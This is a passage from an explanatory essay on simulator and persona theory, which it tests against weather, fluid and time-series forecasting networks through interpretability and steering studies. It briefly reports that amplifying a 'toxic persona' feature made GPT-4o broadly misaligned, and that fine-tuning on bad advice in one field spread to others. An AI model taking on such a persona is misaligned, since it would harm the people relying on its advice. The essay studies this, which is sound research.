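The original Chronos resembles GPT more than its successor does. It sorts values into numbered bins, predicts the next bin as a language model predicts the next token, and samples one step at a time. So how much a system resembles GPT depends more on engineering choices than on whether its data have an author.

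The last row of the table matters most for persona theory, in which the context is evidence about a hidden speaker. A few hundred readings from an unlabelled sensor can similarly be evidence about whether the sensor is in a furnace or a fridge. A global weather state describes most of what matters directly, so there is far less to infer. The data that best fit the comparison with physics therefore leave the least for context to select.

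### Simulation or emulation

The best-known objection to simulator theory appeared as a review on the page of janus's post. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer violet hour attributes it to Habryka. Habryka used "simulator" only for something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, repeatedly applying a transition function. Habryka argued that language models probably don't work this way, because many prediction tasks cannot be solved by retracing what the author did. For example, a web page might list the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. Its author only had to multiply the two primes, but a network that reads the page in order has to factor 8,633 to predict them.

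Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not step a simulation forward, and conceded that janus might have picked a better word. But Davis thought the review missed the point, which was that training on prediction had produced something that fit none of the older categories of AI. Another commenter said the simulation happens in the rollout, where the text is the state and the network, however it works internally, supplies the rule for adding the next token.

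Another reply used GraphCast to explain the difference. The commenter, a self-described former physicist, reserved "emulation" for programs that compute a system's detailed workings, as official weather models do when they divide the air into cells and solve equations for each. GraphCast performs a "simulation" because it reapplies regularities from past weather, which takes far less computation. The commenter warned that these regularities might fail under global warming. On this reading, simulator theory holds that language models work as GraphCast does.

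The terms are not standard, and climate scientists often use "emulator" for the kind of learned substitute, one that needs less computation, that this commenter called a simulation. The contrast is also one of degree, since official models, as the commenter acknowledged, approximate anything smaller than a cell. GraphCast meets much of Habryka's definition because it reaches day ten by applying a transition function forty times. But it doesn't have to follow the air minute by minute within each six-hour step, as a physics model does.

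Weather data differ most from text in how closely the record matches the process that produced it. A language model's rollout steps a text forward, while the process that produced the original text took place in somebody's head. The two can be completely different, as they are for the list of primes. A weather record is itself a rough description of the process, so stepping the record forward comes close to stepping the process forward. Instrument logs also normally list readings in the order events happened. Habryka's objection is therefore much weaker for global weather fields than for text. It weakens less for a single engine sensor, whose readings capture very little of what the engine is doing.

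Habryka also complained that readers had used the theory to argue that language models could never outperform the people they imitate. GraphCast is a counterexample to the general claim that a model cannot outperform the sources of its training data. ECMWF's physics model helped to produce GraphCast's training data, yet GraphCast's forecasts beat those of ECMWF's own system. It could do so because observations corrected the reanalysis at every step, so the data reflect how the weather actually developed, even where the physics model had predicted it wrongly. Janus had made the same point about text, arguing that what a predictor can learn is limited by the structure of the data as a whole and may exceed the ability of any single contributor.

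### What the theory adds for weather

If every successful predictor counts as a simulator, the claim that GraphCast is one may seem empty. The commenter who defended the GraphCast comparison called the claim entirely uncontroversial, because every machine learning model that works reapplies regularities it has learned. Janus later described the post as mostly obvious. RogerDearnaley, an alignment researcher who published a long defence of the theory in March 2026, granted that its basic idea is nearly a tautology, but compared it to evolution, another simple idea with far-reaching consequences. The defence also mentions in passing that networks trained on weather data learn to simulate cyclones much as language models learn to simulate agents.

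The theory does exclude some systems. Habryka objected that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also steps a game forward when it searches for a move. Someone replied that AlphaZero cannot take the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, because its training rewarded winning. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, also differ from simulators because they can leave out what is hard to draw. Janus mentions one that drew anime characters with their hands out of sight. A weather predictor in training cannot avoid difficult storms this way, because the archive determines which storms it must forecast.

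Among predictors, though, the broad definition of a simulator mostly restates how the network was trained, so an engineer who knows the training details learns little from the label. Someone who knew only that GraphCast was a simulator might expect its day-ten forecast to look like real weather, but the forecast is smoother. The strict simulation objective is a better guide because it sets a condition that can be tested, which is that the scoring rule must reward true probabilities. GraphCast's loss fails this test because it rewards only predicting the mean.

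Distinguishing the simulator from its simulacra is also less useful here than for language models, where people easily confuse the two. Hardly anyone would blame GraphCast for the path of a hurricane in its forecast or think the model intended that path.

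## Whether predictors of physical measurements learn the law behind the data

GraphCast can forecast a realistic hurricane, but that doesn't show how the network does it. Experiments with planets and weather mostly count against the idea, suggested by the comparison with physics, that a network that predicts well enough has found the rule that generated its data.

Accurate predictions may not show that a network has learned the law behind its data. Tides are an example. High water comes about every 12 hours and 25 minutes, so someone with a long record can forecast it without knowing its cause. Someone who also tracks the moon knows the hidden state that drives the tide. But they would need the law of gravity to work out that a moon twice as far away would raise tides one eighth as high. Forecasting accurately, representing the hidden state and recovering the law are therefore separate achievements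 that need separate evidence. Researchers check forecasts against data that the network never received in training, and they look for a represented state in its internal activity. To find evidence of a law, they have to use questions or conditions unlike those in training, where a shortcut that fits the training data would fail.

### Orbits predicted without gravity

Planetary orbits make a good test because their law is well known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems with Newton's equations, ignoring the weak pull of the planets on one another. They recorded the positions of the sun and planets every week or every six months, and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins so that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could predict positions as it would predict tokens. The network had 109 million weights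 and trained on 10 million solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

Vafa and colleagues then examined the network's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to learn when many rules fit a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies form a state that determines what happens next. The team created 100 small datasets of quantities that depended only on this state, fine-tuned the network on each, and looked at its answers for other orbits. It often gave different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones, whereas a network that sorted orbits by their Newtonian state should give similar answers for similar states.

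They also asked for the force of gravity itself, which for masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on forces from 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a short formula that fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. Given predictions from a model trained on the true state, the same program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a single law.

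The orbits barely reveal the planets' masses, but this does not explain the five formulas. A sun of mass M gives a planet an acceleration of GM/r², which does not depend on the planet's own mass, so a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path. A network that predicts only positions does not need to tell them apart. But a network that had learned the law could have used a typical mass, and its forces would still have weakened roughly with the square of the distance. None of the five formulas shows forces weakening this way.

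The network could do without the law because many rules agree on the training data. A planet on a circular orbit moves through the same angle in every interval, so its angle θ follows

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁

This rule predicts every circular orbit perfectly, and would still do so if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. Elliptical orbits need a more complicated rule, but Kepler found one nearly eighty years before Newton explained it.

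A network's representation of the state can be just as incomplete. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on Othello games and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. However, Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law from orbital data in 2023, using a network whose architecture they had modified.

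### How small errors grow in weather models

Researchers have checked whether small differences grow in weather models' forecasts as they do in the atmosphere. In physics-based simulations, tiny differences between two atmospheres grow very quickly in areas of rain and storms, then spread to larger and larger weather systems. Because of this growth, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, even near-perfect measurements would not allow useful forecasts much beyond two weeks.

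In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) looked for the butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, another AI model trained on ERA5. They started five forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the weather, and tracked the variance of the winds across the five. In ICON, a physics-based model, this variance grew rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather it only tripled in three days, and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. When the starting differences were as large as in ordinary forecasts, the two models roughly agreed.

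Newer models did no better. In a follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six models, including GraphCast and GenCast, for six signs of the butterfly effect, such as fast early error growth and error growth concentrated where it rains. No model showed all six consistently. Several showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two of them it disappeared entirely when they were run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Selz and Craig found no indication that these failures harm everyday forecasts, which start from much larger errors.

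They suspect the cause lies in the training data. The error in a reanalysis is about a thousand times as large as the differences between their starting states. Two such states are therefore consistent with almost the same range of true atmospheres, so the best forecasts from them are almost identical. If this is right, even an ideal predictor of the reanalysis record would not show the butterfly effect.

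Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, but to what the data leave out. They trained networks of the same design on a simple mathematical system in which 256 fast variables interact with 8 slow ones, somewhat as clouds do with large weather systems. A network that received only the slow variables, at wide intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. In a network that received every variable at the finest interval, errors grew rapidly, much as in the true system, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The system has no measurement error, so errors in the reanalysis can't be the whole explanation.

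Pangu-Weather has the same trade-off. In versions with shorter time steps, small errors grew more like those in ICON, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days with a 24-hour step to 2.0 days with a one-hour step. This evidence is weaker than that from the simple system because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and part of its error growth was larger than is physically possible.

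Hassanzadeh's team also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing make tiny errors grow rapidly when the equations run backwards. But a network trained on ERA5 remained skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The team considered but rejected the idea that AI models learn the weather as one might learn a video, which plays equally well in both directions, citing tests in which such models had learned aspects of atmospheric dynamics. In the simple system, backward prediction failed once the training data were complete.

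In these experiments, the model that forecast the slow variables with lower error did not learn a more faithful rule. It had in effect learned a system in which small errors grow at about an eighth of the true rate. Janus's argument about scoring rules can still hold, because it concerns the best rule for the recorded data, which may differ from the law of the underlying system when the record is coarse.

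In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 forecasts from a single date with each of four weather models that sample many possible futures. GenCast and two other purely data-driven models had about the right amount of kinetic energy at each scale, but the energy did not move from small scales to large ones as it should. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow, came closer to the right transfer but had too little energy at small scales. The researchers suspect that GenCast's problem may come partly from using random noise that is independent at every point.

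### Weather outside the training record

The equations of motion still hold in a record-breaking heatwave, so a network that had learned them should be able to forecast records. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that GraphCast and two other AI weather models underestimated both how often the weather broke the records of 1979–2017 and by how much. They took this as evidence that such models have limited ability to extrapolate.

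Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that the finding doesn't establish this, because a model trained on squared error predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 41 °C and a forecaster correctly gives 38, 40 and 42 °C equal chances. The mean is 40 °C, so it will be 2 °C too low on days that break the record, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

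Van Velthoven's team therefore tested four AI models that forecast a range of possible outcomes, and scored them on both false alarms and missed records. For heat and cold records over land in 2022, the AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at almost every lead time from two to ten days. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger records and longer lead times.

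*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same advantage for heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that even GraphCast, which gives only a single forecast, outperformed HRES on every type of record when both received the same statistical correction. The choice of test matters, and *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) lists differences between studies in their datasets, definitions of an extreme and measures of error.

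Successful forecasts of record-breaking weather are still weak evidence that a network has learned a physical law. England reached 40 °C for the first time in July 2022, but such temperatures are common in southern Spain, so a network might forecast them in England by applying what it learned from Spain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that AI weather models transfer what they learn between regions in this way. They also cite failures on "grey swans", which are possible extremes without precedent in the training data. The study of record-breaking heat does not rule out limits on extrapolation.

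### Features inside GraphCast

A network that hasn't learned the law behind the atmosphere's behavior may still represent the atmosphere's state, including conditions its input doesn't list. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) looks for such representations in GraphCast with sparse autoencoders, the kind of tool used to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

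At each point of its mesh, GraphCast holds a list of 512 numbers, which change with every round of processing. A single number may respond to many unrelated things, so its value means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list h as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Here b is a constant and the weights z measure how strongly each direction d is present. At most 32 of the 4,096 weights can be nonzero at each point. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum as close as possible to h. Because so few directions can be used at each point, a direction is most useful if it stands for something that recurs in the data, such as heavy rain. Researchers call the directions features, and find out what each one stands for by checking where and when it is active.

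One feature from the eighth of GraphCast's 16 rounds was active mainly in tropical cyclones. Its F1 score was 0.48, while the best single number in the list scored 0.01. A feature that marks every cyclone point and nothing else scores 1, and misses and false alarms lower the score. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so 0.48 is far above chance.

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette claim only a correlation, and a feature that followed only the seasons would behave similarly. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The features these autoencoders found also had daily and seasonal cycles, but they mainly marked particular regions of the globe and were much less related to weather.

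To find out whether the cyclone feature affects the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its weight at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Lower weights gave a weaker storm and higher weights a stronger one, on roughly the same path. They then checked whether the altered storms still made physical sense. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward force of pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

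g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f · v

In this equation, v is the speed of the wind around the eye, r the distance from the eye, Z the height of a surface of equal pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes to the feature, the wind and pressure changed together and stayed in this balance. Raising the weight by 50%, the largest increase, produced an unphysical runaway storm.

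The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast uses a representation of cyclones, but much weaker evidence that it has learned the equation. Strong winds go with steep pressure differences in nearly every hurricane in the training data, so a network could learn the pairing from examples. MacMillan and Ouellette also acknowledge that later rounds of processing may have repaired whatever the change disturbed.

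Autoencoders trained on the same activity can find different features, so the cyclone feature might be a product of one training run. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders independently for each of the 16 rounds. They compared the features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 moments in 2018 and 2019. In their main autoencoder for the eighth round, the best feature had a median F1 score of 0.512 for the storm's position, and the next best had 0.203. The best feature's rank correlation with the pattern of low pressure around the eye was 0.644.

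The best score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five autoencoders for that round, and the exact features differed. But in each autoencoder, several features tracked position, and some of these also tracked pressure. In later rounds, the leading features matched the storm's position and pressure six hours ahead better than its current position and pressure, as one would expect from a network computing a forecast. Liu and colleagues didn't alter any features, and they point out that a match doesn't prove that GraphCast relies on the matching feature.

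### Storms as simulacra

Any storm in a forecast is a simulacrum in janus's sense. The studies of GraphCast also found that the network represents the storm, and that changing this representation changes the predicted storm. The storm persists for days in the forecast even though GraphCast carries only the predicted weather from one step to the next and has to detect the storm again each time from the winds and pressures.

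A smuggler in a story can have all of these properties, but he also has wants and beliefs that a language model needs to represent. A storm has no wants or beliefs: it may grow stronger over warm water, but it doesn't go there in order to grow, and it can't be wrong about where the coast is. A network can forecast the storm from the state of the air and sea without representing any aim. The storm therefore isn't a persona, though it meets all of simulator theory's requirements for a simulacrum.

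Changing a storm's representation therefore has narrower effects than changing a persona's. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o misaligned in general. Strengthening the cyclone feature also changes several things at once, because wind and pressure go together in real storms. But a storm has no traits such as honesty or malice, so the change affects only the predicted weather.

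## Selecting a physical regime instead of a character

A network that forecasts physical data may select among physical processes instead of characters. For example, the readings 20, 21 and 22 °C might come from a room on a sunny morning or from an engine that has just started, and the two series will continue very differently. Selecting the right continuation requires several possible processes and a context that helps to tell them apart, but it doesn't require agents.

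### Inferring the process from context

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and then breaks off after Marie Curie's name, GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) explains this ability as inference about a latent variable, called a concept. In the paper's model, every training document has a concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, which determines how one token leads to the next. A network needs to infer the concept to continue a document coherently, and the same inference can find the concept that the examples in a prompt share.

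The prediction follows the formula for persona selection, with a concept in place of a speaker. Xie and colleagues proved that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, if the examples distinguish the concepts clearly enough. The average over all concepts then approaches the prediction of the right one. The proof assumes that the right concept belongs to the family that generated the training data, but it doesn't assume a person, since a concept in their model is a table of transition probabilities between hidden states.

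An oscillator illustrates the same inference for a physical process. Let x be the position of a weight on a spring, recorded at regular intervals while small random jolts disturb it:

x(t+1) = 2cos(ω) · x(t) − x(t−1) + noise

Here ω is the frequency, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose there are two equally likely regimes, a slow one where 2cos(ω) is 1 and a cycle takes six steps, and a fast one where 2cos(ω) is 0 and a cycle takes four. If the first two readings are 1.0 and 0.5, the predicted third reading is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 in the slow regime and 0 − 1.0 = −1.0 in the fast one.

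The third reading turns out to be −0.6. It misses the slow regime's prediction by 0.1 and the fast regime's by 0.4, so the odds in favour of the slow regime are

exp[(0.4² − 0.1²) / (2 · 0.25²)] = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 to 1

The slow regime now has a probability of about 77%. For the fourth reading, it predicts −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, while the fast regime predicts −0.5. The mean forecast is

0.77 · (−1.1) + 0.23 · (−0.5) ≈ −0.96

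If the fourth reading is −1.0, the odds rise to about 23 to 1 in favor of the slow regime, which then determines nearly all of the next forecast.

After three readings, a network could also commit to the more likely regime and forecast −1.1. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) distinguishes this strategy, called model selection, from model averaging, which gives −0.96 here. Averaging has the lower expected squared error. The two strategies give nearly the same forecast once one regime has nearly all the weight.

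The oscillator also shows why a predictor may need to see more past values than the process depends on. A predictor that knows the frequency needs only the last two readings, but it needs a third to learn anything about the frequency. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (Butera, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a process depends on its last P values, and these leave its identity uncertain, no predictor can reach the lowest possible error with only P values. The best predictor limited to P values has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the noise plus the variance between the forecasts of the processes that remain plausible. After the first two oscillator readings, both terms equal 0.0625, so uncertainty about the regime doubles the expected squared error.

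Butera and colleagues tested whether two existing forecasting models, Moirai2 and TimerXL, use context in this way. They gave each model a short recent window and an older stretch of the same series, separated by two weeks. The older readings should have little direct influence on the values to be forecast, but they come from the same process. On most of the four datasets, which covered traffic, energy and climate, lengthening the older stretch affected accuracy much as lengthening the recent window did. The models may have copied a daily pattern from the older stretch, but such a pattern also helps identify the process.

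### Training on invented processes

Some developers now train networks specifically for this kind of inference. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). They repeatedly drew a random process from a chosen distribution, called the prior, and used the process to generate a small dataset. They then hid some of the values and trained a transformer to predict them from the rest. Because the loss is a proper scoring rule, its average is lowest when the network's forecast equals the average of all the processes' predictions, weighted by each process's probability given the visible data. In tests on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the exact answer is known, the network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from that answer.

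TabPFN applies the method to tables. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was pre-trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets, drawn from random models of cause and effect. Given a table of patients with known diagnoses and a row for a new patient, TabPFN predicts the missing diagnosis without changing its weights. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the current version accepts up to a million rows and ranks first on seven benchmarks. It also beat a TabPFN model specialised for time series on a forecasting benchmark, despite having no further training on such data.

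The French company Mistral took a similar approach with Timestral, a family of forecasting models that it pre-trained entirely on synthetic series and then trained further on a mix of real and synthetic ones. *Timestral* (2026) interprets the training data of such models as a Bayesian prior. Too much unpredictable variation in the data makes forecasts too uncertain even for regular series, and too little makes the model overconfident. The largest Timestral model leads three forecasting benchmarks.

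These systems are good evidence that selection doesn't depend on agents. Programmers wrote the generators behind the synthetic series, but no driver, trader or writer caused any of the values. *Timestral* also cites forecasters trained without any real data, including a version of Chronos-2 that performed only slightly worse than the full model.

But real networks only approximate the Bayesian ideal. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine forecasting models, including Chronos-2, on series with known laws. They used probes to test whether a parameter such as frequency or slope could be read from a model's internal activity. They also generated pairs of histories that had the same noise but differed in one parameter, and compared the change in the forecast with the change the law implied. As a reference, they used an ideal observer who knew the law and details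 such as the noise level.

In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, the probes did at least 95% as well as this observer. But the forecasts' median response was only 46% of the observer's, and three models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction when the slope of a trend changed. For simple oscillations like the one above, the best model reached 64% and the worst 3%. Even an ideal predictor might fall short of 100% without the observer's extra information, but lacking that information would hardly explain responses in the wrong direction.

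Yang and colleagues could produce the correct responses by editing the networks' internal activity directly, but changing the history usually moved the activity in a direction almost unrelated to those edits. A probe can therefore find a regime in a network whose forecasts barely depend on it. Evidence that a network selects a regime has to include its forecasts.

### Steering a simulated fluid

Walrus, a model of fluids and similar systems, also has to infer regimes from context. In *Walrus*, McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.3-billion-weight model on 19 kinds of simulation, including plasmas, sound waves and exploding stars. It receives a few successive snapshots and predicts the change from the last one to the next. It doesn't receive coefficients such as viscosity, and the interval between snapshots varied at random during training, so it has to infer both from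 the snapshots.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in Walrus's activity that correspond to physical features, much as other researchers extract persona vectors from language models. They worked mainly with shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another and may roll up into vortices. They ran Walrus on simulations with and without vortices, recorded the activity in its last block before the output stage, and normalised it at each position. They then calculated the vorticity direction by subtracting the average normalised activity without vortices from the average with them.

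For diffusion, they compared two fluids of equal viscosity, with dye spreading fifty times as fast in one as in the other. For speed, they compared physically identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. During a rollout, they added a multiple of the chosen direction to the activity at every position and time step, then rescaled the activity to its original size.

Subtracting the vorticity direction gradually removed two large vortices, and adding it to a smooth flow created vortices. Suppressing all change could explain the removal, because Walrus predicts changes and the smooth initial flow would have persisted without them, but it could not explain the creation of vortices. Adding the diffusion direction blurred the boundary between layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. Adding the speed direction made vortices form earlier, and subtracting it made them form later.

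The directions also worked in other physical systems. For these tests, Fear and colleagues usually averaged each direction over all positions, because a vortex in one system may have no counterpart at the same place in another. In a fluid heated from below, adding the vorticity direction made convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger. In a simulation of colliding gases, it produced more rotation, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices would be expected. The speed direction made the fronts move faster. Even in a chemical reaction in which nothing flows, the vorticity direction turned drifting spots of chemical into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation that applies beyond fluids.

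The evidence is mostly images, and it is hard to judge whether a steered simulation is physically correct, because the intervention forces a feature onto a system that wouldn't otherwise have it. When Fear and colleagues kept the spatial layout of the vorticity direction, adding the direction and subtracting it both increased convection, with the zones of high and low pressure swapped. A flow far from forming vortices needed such strong steering that its pressure and velocity became unphysical.

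Vorticity is also not strictly a regime. The simulations with vortices covered the same range of viscosities as those without, so the direction describes how a flow looks more than the setting that governs it. Diffusion and speed are closer to regimes because they determine how a given flow develops from one snapshot to the next.

*Sparse probes and murky physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) found less order inside Walrus. The study trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared its 22,528 features with enstrophy, a measure of total rotation in a flow. In one simulation, the best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time. But about a tenth of all the features had correlations above the chance threshold, and where a feature was active could change completely between time steps. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different methods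 on different layers. A direction averaged over many simulations may steer the output even if the network has no single, stable feature for rotation.

### Steering a rolling ball

Video models allow researchers to compare steering with a written instruction. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied three diffusion models that generate a video from a starting image and a prompt. They trained probes on simulated videos of a rolling ball, then used the probe for the ball's direction to steer new videos. They gave each patch of the video its own steering vector and applied the vectors only during the first quarter of the denoising steps.

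They tested steering on 52 random seeds that produced a ball rolling left when nobody intervened. For comparison, they used a prompt saying that the ball rolls out at the right edge and left the activity unchanged. As a negative control, they reversed the steering direction, which should never make the ball roll right.

| Model | Push to the right: ball rolls right | Prompt for the right: ball rolls right | Reversed push: ball rolls right | Reversed push: ball still rolls left |
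|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The control makes it unlikely that just any sufficiently strong disturbance would have sent the ball to the right. But after the reversed push, a tracking program could no longer classify the ball as rolling left in many videos, even though both the original motion and the push were to the left. The intervention therefore often disrupts the motion as well as redirecting it. All the test videos started from left-rolling seeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same method can turn a ball from right to left.

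Kneifl and colleagues could also read the strength of gravity from the models' activity. In Wan 2.1, a probe accounted for 92% of the variation in gravity across videos of a ball in flight, although no single frame reveals how strong gravity is. But they could steer only the direction in which a ball rolled. Accurate probes for other quantities required averaging activity over many patches, and pushing the activity along a direction found this way damaged the video before it changed the motion. Gravity is a regime because it determines how any thrown ball moves, whereas a direction of travel belongs to one ball. The experiment therefore shows control over a simulacrum but not over the regime that governs it.

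### Regimes and the four conditions

Regime selection requires training data from varied processes, just as persona selection requires data from varied agents. If every oscillator in the training data had a six-step cycle, the network could build that frequency into its weights and would not need to infer it from context. Models of market order flow likewise generalise to new conditions only after training on many regimes. Two readings from an oscillator don't determine the third, so a good predictor also has to track the frequency, just as a predictor of text may have to track a trait such as the writer's temper.

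Physical traits can also come in bundles, partly because physical laws link them. A vortex has low pressure at its centre, and when Fear and colleagues induced vortices in shear flow, the pressure and velocity changed along with the dye. Other traits tend to occur together in the data. Suppose the oscillator is the vibration of a factory machine, and that slow machines run hot 80% of the time and fast ones 20%. These numbers are invented. Before the third reading, the chance that the machine runs hot is 50%. The reading of −0.6 raises it to 0.77 · 0.8 + 0.23 · 0.2, or about 66%, but only because it gives information about the regime. The same calculation explains why bad advice about cars raised the chance of bad advice about medicine.

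Bundles of the second kind depend on how the data were made. The shear-flow simulations behind the vorticity direction covered every combination of four viscosities and seven ratios of viscosity to diffusion. Knowing a simulation's viscosity therefore gives no information about its ratio, even if the two are correlated in real liquids. A physical bundle can also be hard to distinguish from a side effect of the method. In the simulation of colliding gases, Walrus's speed direction also created rotation along a shock front. Faster development may itself produce more rotation, or the direction may include some vorticity because the faster shear flows had more time to form vortices.

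Like the storms in GraphCast's forecasts, a physical bundle contains no attitudes towards people, however tightly its members are connected. The condition on outputs has a physical counterpart, since Walrus outputs the next state of the simulated fluid, but that state isn't an act towards anyone. Kindness is a disposition to treat people according to their needs, so a kind adviser explains a diagnosis differently to a frightened patient than to a colleague. A chat model can do this because the conversation gives it evidence about the person it is answering. Walrus receives velocities, pressures and similar quantities, but no information about who will read the forecast, so adding vorticity changes the predicted flow in the same way for every reader.

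A kind Assistant treats the person reading its reply kindly, whereas a steered forecast only shows its reader a fluid with more vortices. If the real fluid has no such vortices, the forecast is just less accurate. An engineer may still want it, for instance to find out how a pipe would cope with rougher flow, but whether it helps or harms anyone depends on how the engineer uses it.

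## The argument that no helpful character can be selected where the data contain no agents

Steering can add vortices to a forecast, but it can't make the forecast considerate. A more general argument would rule out selecting a helpful character in any network whose training data contain no agents:

1. Prompting and post-training only change how much weight the network gives to sources that it already represents.
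2. A network that predicts data without agents represents no agents.
3. The network's outputs are measurements and not anybody's words or acts.

Therefore neither prompting nor post-training can select a helpful character from such a network.

The claims about reweighting and missing agents are enough for the conclusion. The claim about measurements supports it separately, because it would still do so if the network represented people, as in the example of a town's electricity demand.

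### Why a missing source stays missing

If fine-tuning works like Bayesian conditioning, a source's weight after training is proportional to its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to each example. A source that starts with zero weight therefore stays at zero, however many examples there are and however well it would have explained them.

This also limits what the network can predict. Its forecast is a weighted average of its sources' forecasts, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Suppose an earthquake forecaster distinguishes quiet faults, which have a 1% chance of a large shock in any week, from active faults, which have a 10% chance. For one fault, the network gives "quiet" a weight of 0.9 and "active" a weight of 0.1, so it forecasts a 1.9% chance. Its engineers want more cautious warnings, so they fine-tune it on two examples of weeks when a large shock struck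 that fault. The odds that the fault is active rise to (0.1 / 0.9) · 10², or about 11 to 1, and the forecast rises to about 9%, still below the 10% maximum.

A thousand more examples could not push the predicted risk past 10%. A cautious adviser might overstate the risk as 30%, but none of the network's data came from such an adviser. The fine-tuning has changed which kind of fault the network predicts without making it careful about people.

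A source can still be selected if its starting weight is very small, as long as it isn't zero. If a source starts with a weight of one in a million and predicts each example ten times as well as its rivals, it reaches even odds after six examples. The argument therefore works only if helpful characters are absent from the network, not just rare.

### Behaviour that training builds

Whether training a network resembles applying Bayes' rule is an empirical question. Byrnes (2025) gives a partly invented example in *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why future AI systems may be hard to align with human interests. An untrained network might produce a correct answer to a difficult proof question with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training might raise this to 0.1%, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In this example, pre-training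 multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and all the later training adds about 8 more. Byrnes concludes that post-training mostly favours some patterns from pre-training over others, but expects this may stop being true as reinforcement learning grows.

The same example also counts against the premise that training only reweights existing sources. The untrained network contained no mathematician to select, yet training produced the ability to write proofs, so training can also build new sources.

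It is unclear how much post-training adds to what a model learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data. But they also cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small pre-trained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They mention another comparison in which fewer than 1% of internal features were specific to the post-trained model.

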